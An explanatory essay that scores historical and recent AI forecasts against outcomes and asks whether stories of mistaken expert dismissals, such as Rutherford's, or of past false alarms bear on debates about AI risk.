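For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources. Simon's line about "any work a man can do" comes from 1960, although people often date it to 1965. The rest of the passage is more modest. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of problems and serving customers face to face. So he was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, but he didn't predict that they would replace everyone by then.

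The Minsky quotation may be an invention. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist who reported it made errors elsewhere, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could roam the moon for months. Discarding the quotation doesn't improve Minsky's forecasting record much, though, because he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

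Urmson was stating a goal, but he clearly thought his team could reach it. By 2020 the company offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix. The cars have since improved a great deal, so he was right that it could be done but wrong about the date.

Hinton predicted both that networks would read scans better than radiologists and that the world would need fewer radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown, which is evidence against the second prediction but doesn't settle the first. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about jobs.

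All of these examples appear in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the 2026 catalogue that has no category for forecasts that came true. Its scoring also tends to add failures. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future." The archive gives this a deadline of 2021. Mark Zuckerberg said that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to beat people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition, and the archive counts this goal as a falsified prediction. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. If a forecaster gives events like this a 60% chance, four in ten should fail to happen, so one miss is weak evidence about Good's judgment.

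The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts successes as well as failures. In September 2026, one of its five settled forecasts (20%) had succeeded. But it records what it calls the "loudest public predictions," and a prediction usually gets attention because most people think it unlikely. The sample is also very small. If the three other forecasts listed as on track came true before anything else was settled, the success rate would rise to 50%.

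### Why the early forecasts all failed together

Until an event first happens, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong, however good the forecasters are. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, someone who said in 2015 that it was twenty years away will have been exactly right, but in 2034 a list of forecasts whose dates had passed would still show only failures. Laplace's rule is useless here. After 15 failures out of 15, it gives a 16/17 chance, or 94%, that the next forecast is wrong too, and it would give at least that on the day before human-level AI arrived.

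The failed forecasts aren't independent of one another. No human-level machine existed in 2000, and that one fact refuted the forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky. It also confirmed every forecast that such a machine would take longer, but hardly anyone collects those.

Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore rejected the kind of early date that Simon and Minsky are famous for predicting. The largest group was right, since computers had not reached that level by 2022.

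Some researchers had doubts even earlier. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said that tasks like recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer from any that existed then. At the same meeting, John Pierce of Bell Labs heard Minsky's bets on what computers would do and asked how long he would have to wait to see it happen.

Muehlhauser concludes that extreme optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow commercial jobs. A search for individual published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Researchers had noticed the earlier failures, and when they coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, they were warning each other not to oversell the field again.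 So the story that AI researchers have promised human-level machines within a generation ever since the 1950s leaves out the cautious years between the early burst of optimism and another one decades later.

### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes. It used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organization, had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of these gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

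They found some support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts' forecasts were no different from those of amateurs, or from those already known to be wrong. They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

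The comparison of experts with amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a forecast rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. Several people, including Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noted that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

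Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by what they actually did.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are very small, and the 54% is probably seven forecasts out of 13. Still, only about a quarter of the forecasts by ordinary AI researchers fit the joke. People who devote their careers to building general AI are presumably more likely to think it is close.

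The resemblance between today's forecasts and failed ones is also weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast from 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted a date within 42 years. So the failed forecasts were bound to be mostly short-range, regardless of the forecasters' skill.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 forecasts. Its editors removed duplicates, survey averages entered as if one person had made them, and some forecasts that weren't about general AI. They also added forecasts that the collection had lacked. All six forecasts from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the dataset's median. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. So early forecasters were more optimistic than later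 ones, at least among people who published dates.

People who publish dates are an unusual group, however. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than their forecasts did. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) mentions that by 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including survey answers, so the 65 are a small part of the whole.

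### The survey that looked right

A fairer test scores every forecast in a set collected before the outcomes were known. In 2016 Katja Grace, who found the error above, and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 researchers replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, noted that many of the predicted dates fell within the next decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable the experts were.

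Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Alexander scored the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. The experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. The outcome fell outside their 90% confidence range only once, when AI failed to master the video game Angry Birds.

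The errors did have a pattern. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language and programming had advanced faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly. The experts could therefore seem too cautious or too optimistic, depending on whether someone scored only the language milestones or only laundry folding by robots.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different experts. When Alexander scored the new forecasts, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the experts expected and none later. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, when the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

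Alexander suspects that many experts were expressing how hard a task sounded, so they always placed a moderately hard one five to ten years away. From 2016 to 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved without new evidence if experts had been predicting fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always said "six years from now". If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel did well partly because progress happened to match the schedule that sounded reasonable.

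The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than when Alexander scored them. The panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. That forecast was still unresolved in 2023, so it didn't affect the score, but AI has since reached the milestone, about forty years early. The 2022 panel had changed the date to 2037, its largest revision toward an earlier date, but that was still about a decade too late.

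### Tournaments

Surveys ask busy people for quick answers, so practiced forecasters may do better. *Superforecasters* are people with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, sponsored a contest in which superforecasters predicted benchmark scores a year ahead, and Planned Obsolescence describes the results. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the best score at the time was 44%. The forecasters expected it to reach 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of high school competition problems, the best score was about 7%. They expected 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs.

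In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts considered threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions to be settled. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI went on to do. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students.

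| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. But one general improvement in language models produced all four, so the experts' real advantage was much smaller. Both groups also overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters who simply disliked dramatic predictions would not have underestimated AI and also overestimated green technology.

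People who follow AI closely made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and recruited through an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The skeptical argument implies that we should ignore these people, yet their median forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, for example, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%.

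Progress then exceeded enthusiasts' forecasts too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most on the same panel. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

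Forecasters missed most badly on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Other experts had shifted to somewhat earlier dates by then. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

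Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date because it needed an insight nobody yet had. They were right that such insights are hard to predict, which also means they can come early.

### Too early, then too late

The best-known forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were much too early, and most recorded forecasts of the 2020s have been too late. Someone who looks only at forecasts made before 1990 could therefore conclude that AI forecasters always promise too much, and someone who starts in 2021 could conclude the opposite, because they chose different periods.

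The early forecasts that people quote, though, are mostly about human-level AI, while the recent ones are mostly about test scores a year or two ahead. No forecast of human-level AI has yet come true, and some recent ones were also too early, such as Elon Musk's prediction, listed in the AI Forecast Ledger, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The recent misses on test scores are also closely related, since most concern mathematics, programming or language, so they are not a dozen separate surprises.

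Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months. A listener who allowed for that delay would have been close to the truth, and closer than one who dismissed the forecasts entirely.

Forecasts of economic effects have a different record from forecasts of test scores. Revenue, one such effect, has repeatedly beaten expectations. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Todd notes that even *AI 2027*, a scenario with an unusually fast takeoff, put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading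 companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

Jobs have changed much less. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The famous wrong forecasts about jobs, such as Hinton's, came from individuals who expected a whole profession to shrink within a few years. Public concern has also grown more slowly than AI enthusiasts expected. Epoch AI's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

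So far, accuracy on these short-range questions doesn't help much in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the danger from AI or other sources by 2100. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later.

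### Would a correction have helped?

If forecasters have a known bias, adjusting for it should improve their forecasts. A skeptic in early 2025 who thought AI enthusiasts always exaggerate might have halved the progress they expected. The table applies that rule to the median forecasts in Epoch AI's data. The first five rows are benchmarks of programming, research engineering, computer security, computer use and mathematics.

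| Question | Starting point | Forecast | Forecast with half the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 48.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 42% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 21% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $10.4 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

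The correction makes six of the seven forecasts worse and improves only the one about public concern. (SWE-Bench is arguable. A new OpenAI model raised the starting point to 71.7% around the time of the survey, and half the expected gain from there gives almost exactly the right answer.)

Raising forecasts to correct for past underestimates doesn't work either. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the score on MATH rose about seven times as much as the forecasters expected. Multiplying the gain people expected on FrontierMath in 2025 by seven gives a forecast of 268%, but the maximum score is 100%.

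Corrections based on past errors diverge even more for long-range forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, which asked when AI would beat all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. Simon's ten-year chess forecast took forty years to come true, and stretching the new forecast by the same factor of four gives 2122. AI solved a Millennium problem in about a seventeenth of the time forecast in the 2024 survey, and shrinking the new forecast by that factor gives late 2027. The two dates are 95 years apart, though both corrections are based on actual errors by experts.

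It also isn't always clear which forecast one would be correcting. The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Alexander reports that the median answer was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for the full automation of every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing.

Looking at the record of the thing being forecast has worked better than looking at the record of the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that across its 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. That was partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so the result may not carry over to AI. But Todd gives a similar account of what went wrong with the forecasts of early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd, unsure whether that would last, often aimed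 halfway between the new trend and the old one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also thought in percentage points, which makes a rise from 2% to 4% look trivial, although it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters can also set up their predictions so that a bias shows without anyone arguing about which examples to remember. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes five pairs of forecasts about what AI would do during the year, each with an easier task that the forecaster thought 80% likely and a harder one at 20%. If those probabilities were well judged, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it managed nearly all ten, the forecaster was too cautious.

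Old failures are most useful when we know what caused them and can check whether the cause is still present. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have the core of human intellect. They took success at one demanding task as a sign that the rest was close. Hinton's forecast went wrong in a similar way, by treating reading scans as the whole of a radiologist's job. That mistake is a good reason to be careful with a prediction that hospitals will need half as many radiologists by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will pass the radiologists' exams.

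## Do famous wrong dismissals and false alarms tell us anything about AI?

Two popular arguments about AI risk are based on past mistaken predictions but reach opposite conclusions. One is that leading physicists dismissed nuclear energy shortly before other physicists released it, so the experts who dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) may also be wrong. The other is that people once feared coffee, or expected overpopulation to cause worldwide starvation, and these fears didn't come true, so fears about AI are also unfounded.

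Scott Alexander, the blogger who scored the surveys of AI researchers, criticized the second argument in 2024 on Astral Codex Ten. Somebody had posted a long thread about old fears of coffee and concluded that AI would also turn out to be safe. Alexander compared this to concluding that AI is a fish because a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish. He then wondered why a similar argument he had once liked was any better. In that argument, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, tells how Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen.

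If such a story is only meant to prove that error is possible, Alexander replies that few people claim to be completely certain, and that a single case needn't make even a very confident person humbler. A lottery ticket holder can be very sure of losing even though somebody wins. Alexander may be slightly too strict here. If someone argues that a thing can't happen because a great expert ruled it out, one mistaken expert does refute the rule they are relying on. But that only raises the probability above zero, and people in AI debates mostly disagree about how far.

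A story can also remind listeners of similar cases. Rutherford's mistake recalls other failed claims of impossibility, and the coffee story recalls the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But Alexander points out that listeners also know of cases on the other side. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, and the experts who called perpetual motion impossible were right. For these reminders to support an argument about AI, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, or that failed claims of impossibility are more common than sound ones. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

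Alexander also considers whether the coffee story could be one modest piece of evidence among many, just as Russia's good tanks might be one reason to expect it to win its war in Ukraine. But a war has perhaps a hundred such aspects, and anyone looking for a Russian advantage would find at least one, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A past alarm picked at random would count for a little more. Suppose a listener thinks the share of alarms that prove false is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. If one randomly chosen alarm proved false, the chance that the next one is false would rise from 50% to 58%. Alexander adds that we usually have much better evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

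The coffee example doesn't fit the argument. According to the thread, kings and queens feared that coffeehouses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that coffeehouse meetings did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Some writers accept track-record arguments only when they favour their own side. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) answer claims that some advance is impossible by saying that many of today's AI systems would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Yet they also write that using the past to support skepticism about AI risk "stands on shaky ground." They may have good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the history alone doesn't justify doing so.

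### What Rutherford and Szilard did

On September 11, 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester about turning one element into another. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the next day's report in *The Times*. Rutherford said that these processes might yield "very much more energy than the proton supplied," but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy from them. He said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine."

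He was discussing experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at light elements such as lithium. When a lithium nucleus captures a proton, it splits into two helium nuclei and releases about 17 million electronvolts, 34 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 500,000 volts. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so at that voltage only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. The experimenters therefore got back roughly one unit of energy for every three million they put in. Backreaction compares getting power this way to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN.

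How wrong Rutherford was depends on which account one reads. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has no qualification about averages and calls hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine." *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, also says that scientists had split the atom into "at least eighty constituents," which is probably a garbled reference to the eighty-odd known elements. In the narrowest account, Rutherford spoke only of the means then available, and he was correct. In the broadest, he added that people would probably never control atomic energy on a commercial scale, which was badly wrong.

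Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarizes, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the idea because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's theory is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public whether he was hiding his expectations or had none.

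Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He was thinking about it while crossing a street when he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Russell's figure of 24 hours is uncertain, since Szilard later dated the moment only to the fall of 1933. Nobody had suggested a nuclear chain reaction when Rutherford spoke, so he hadn't called one impossible.

Szilard's idea used a different process, so it didn't contradict Rutherford's arithmetic. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one reaction would lead to two, then four, then eight. The 80th doubling would produce about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The energy needed to start the process would therefore hardly matter. But Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this.

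He looked for one for five years. His first candidate was beryllium, because the published masses implied that its nucleus could break up into two helium nuclei and a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. A patent he applied for in 1934 relied on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had shown to exist. He had named uranium and thorium in one draft claim but removed that claim. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls testing indium in 1938, because it seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should, and finding that neutrons didn't split it. He had assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and on December 21 that year he wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

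That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiments that led to the discovery of fission, in which a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two large pieces. When Szilard heard the news in January 1939, he saw at once that the pieces would have too many neutrons for their charge and should therefore release some. He cancelled his letter to the Admiralty, borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. On March 3, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

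Popular versions tend to shorten this. One example is *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It goes straight from Szilard's idea on the street in 1933 to Fermi's reply of "Nuts!", which came in 1939, after the discovery of fission. Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it."

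The full story gives both sides of the AI debate less support. Doubting Szilard in 1936 would have been reasonable, because he had not found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. A discovery that neither he nor his doubters had foreseen later made one possible. Fermi's 10% wasn't necessarily a mistake either, since one in ten possibilities given that probability should come true. Rabi objected to treating a 10% chance of death as small, and people in AI debates still argue about this. Alexander describes one camp that treats any uncertainty as a reason to expect safety, and another that multiplies even a 1% chance of disaster by the size of the disaster. He adds that nobody has a good theory of how small a probability has to be before this multiplication stops making sense.

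### Elderly scientists and invented quotations

Rutherford's talk included a story about an eminent doubter, Lord Kelvin. According to *Nature*'s report, Kelvin had accepted in 1904 that radium atoms change into other atoms, but by 1907 he no longer found the evidence satisfactory. The physicist Oliver Lodge suggested in a letter to *The Times* that Kelvin would change his mind if he read the evidence. Kelvin, then in his eighties, replied that he had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and was still unconvinced.

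The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made a rule out of such cases in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, which uses Rutherford as an example. According to Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist (in physics, Clarke wrote, this means over thirty) is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible.

Clarke was partly joking, and he supported the law with chosen examples rather than a count. The record would also tend to fit his law even if scientists judged possibility and impossibility equally well. A success at any time refutes a claim that something is impossible, and no number of failed attempts conclusively confirms it. But a claim that something is possible can almost never be refuted if it has no deadline, because success might still come next century.

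Isaac Asimov later proposed an exception. He wrote that if the public enthusiastically takes up an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. Asimov was thinking about which dismissals people remember. Scientists reject many proposals from cranks, and hardly anyone writes a book about the proposals that deserved rejection.

Some of the best-known failed dismissals never happened. Alexander mentions the supposed prediction of a world market for "maybe five computers," which people usually attribute to IBM's president Thomas Watson in 1943. Nobody has found any record that he said it. The line may come from a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son said that IBM had expected five orders for a new computer on a sales trip and had come home with 18. Charles Duell, the head of the US patent office, supposedly declared in 1899 that there was nothing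 left to invent. There is no evidence for that either, and Duell expected the twentieth century's inventions to surpass all earlier ones.

Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning." But the more famous sentence attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, has no reliable source. Invented quotations like this one tend to be short, absolute and easy to prove wrong. Genuine doubts usually come with conditions, as Rutherford's did in *The Times*, so a collection that includes invented quotations makes experts seem more dogmatic than they were.

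Many claims of impossibility have held up. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting the angle. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine since, and mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that the three constructions are impossible with a ruler and compass. But three years before the announcement, an Academy committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier had wrongly concluded that a meteorite people saw fall near the village of Lucé hadn't come from the sky.

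The claims in the first group hold for every possible method. A machine that runs forever and does useful work would need energy from nowhere, whatever its design. Rutherford's calculation applied only to firing charged particles at nuclei, so he could be right about that and still wrong about nuclear power. Most dismissals of superintelligence are closer to Rutherford's, because the critics argue that present methods lack something. A few people have tried to give a more general proof. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argued from Gödel's theorem that no computer can match human mathematical insight, but most logicians reject his argument.

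### Counting false alarms

There has been one serious attempt to count false alarms, although Alexander doubted that anyone had tried. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, including some from industry, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

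They then checked each case against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't real. Only four cases qualified: a mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

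Of the other 84, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 cases people had raised an alarm but regulators had done nothing. The critics had considered too narrow a set of risks in seven cases, and the remaining six involved a trade-off between risks.

This count uses a narrower definition of a false alarm than the everyday one. Its four cases exclude the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government withdrew the vaccine. They also exclude the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. The table leaves out the 13 cases of trade-offs and narrow definitions, and shows how much the result depends on what counts as false.

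| Cases counted as false alarms | False | Real | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that met both conditions | 4 | 28 | 13% |
| Those plus the 11 that led to no regulation | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Those plus the 32 undecided cases | 47 | 28 | 63% |

The count in the second row is probably too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. The count in the third row is almost certainly too high, because some of the undecided risks will turn out to be real.

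Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the study for the opposite reason. Cox argued that it classed many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or an ambiguous statistical link as proof of causation. A study that did this would find few false alarms even if there were many. Some of the classifications do look doubtful. For example, the 28 risks classed as real include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which most food safety agencies consider safe in ordinary amounts.

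A yes-or-no classification also leaves out the size of the harm. In the 1980s people worried that acid rain would damage forests and lakes. A 1996 federal assessment found no known damage to most forests but clear harm to some sensitive ones, such as high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call that a real risk, but anyone who expected most American forests to die would still have been wrong. Warnings about AI would raise the same problem if AI did serious damage without killing everyone.

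The 88 cases are also a selected sample. Most came from a handful of books and articles by people who thought that governments regulate too much, so the list should contain the best examples those critics could find. That makes it a good test of the critics, who did badly even after a generous allowance for Cox's objections. It can't provide a base rate for warnings in general, though, because it leaves out warnings that nobody disputed and false alarms that everyone forgot. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, but they didn't count neglected dangers in the same way. They refer to an earlier volume in the series, whose editors had chosen only cases of that kind. (The editors had also asked industry for examples of false alarms, and got no suitable ones.)

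The swine flu false alarm came partly from arguments based on past patterns. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and a theory that they came every eleven years made another in 1977 seem plausible, although strictly it pointed to 1979. According to another theory, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and nearly sixty had passed since the 1918 pandemic. Officials also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died or became ill as a result, but the epidemic never came. All three arguments relied on a very short series of past epidemics. Yet Hansen and Tickner think the decision may have been reasonable given what was at stake, which is similar to Rabi's point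 about Fermi's 10%.

### Do people always panic about new technology?

Nearly all of the 88 cases concern chemicals, food, radiation or disease. People who dismiss fears about AI are more often thinking of the panics over novels, radio, comic books and video games. The psychologist Amy Orben described this pattern in a 2020 article, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. One of her examples is a 1941 study in which the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies.

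Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People become alarmed about a new technology and its effect on the young, and politicians ask scientists for answers. Researchers then start almost from scratch, without using what was learned about the previous technology. Before they can agree, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

Orben's complaint is that research comes too slowly and repeats itself, not that the fears were baseless, though this pattern is sometimes cited as evidence that they were. If concern about radio faded because television arrived, the end of the panic doesn't show whether radio did any harm. The pattern is good evidence that people will worry about a popular new technology whether or not it is dangerous, so public worry about AI would be weak evidence of danger by itself. The pattern is little help in judging a specific technical argument,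 such as one about whether developers can reliably control a system more capable than they are.

### Warnings that people act on

A correct warning can later look false because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering. Ozone depletion is one of the 88 alleged false alarms because a 1994 book dismissed it, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, a world without the agreement lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

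Warnings that prevent harm can look like false alarms, which can badly distort a count. Suppose experts issue 150 warnings, of which 100 are correct and 50 are false. People act on 60 of the correct ones and prevent the harm. An observer later sees 40 disasters and 110 warnings after which nothing happened, and concludes that 73% of the warnings were false, although the true figure is 33%.

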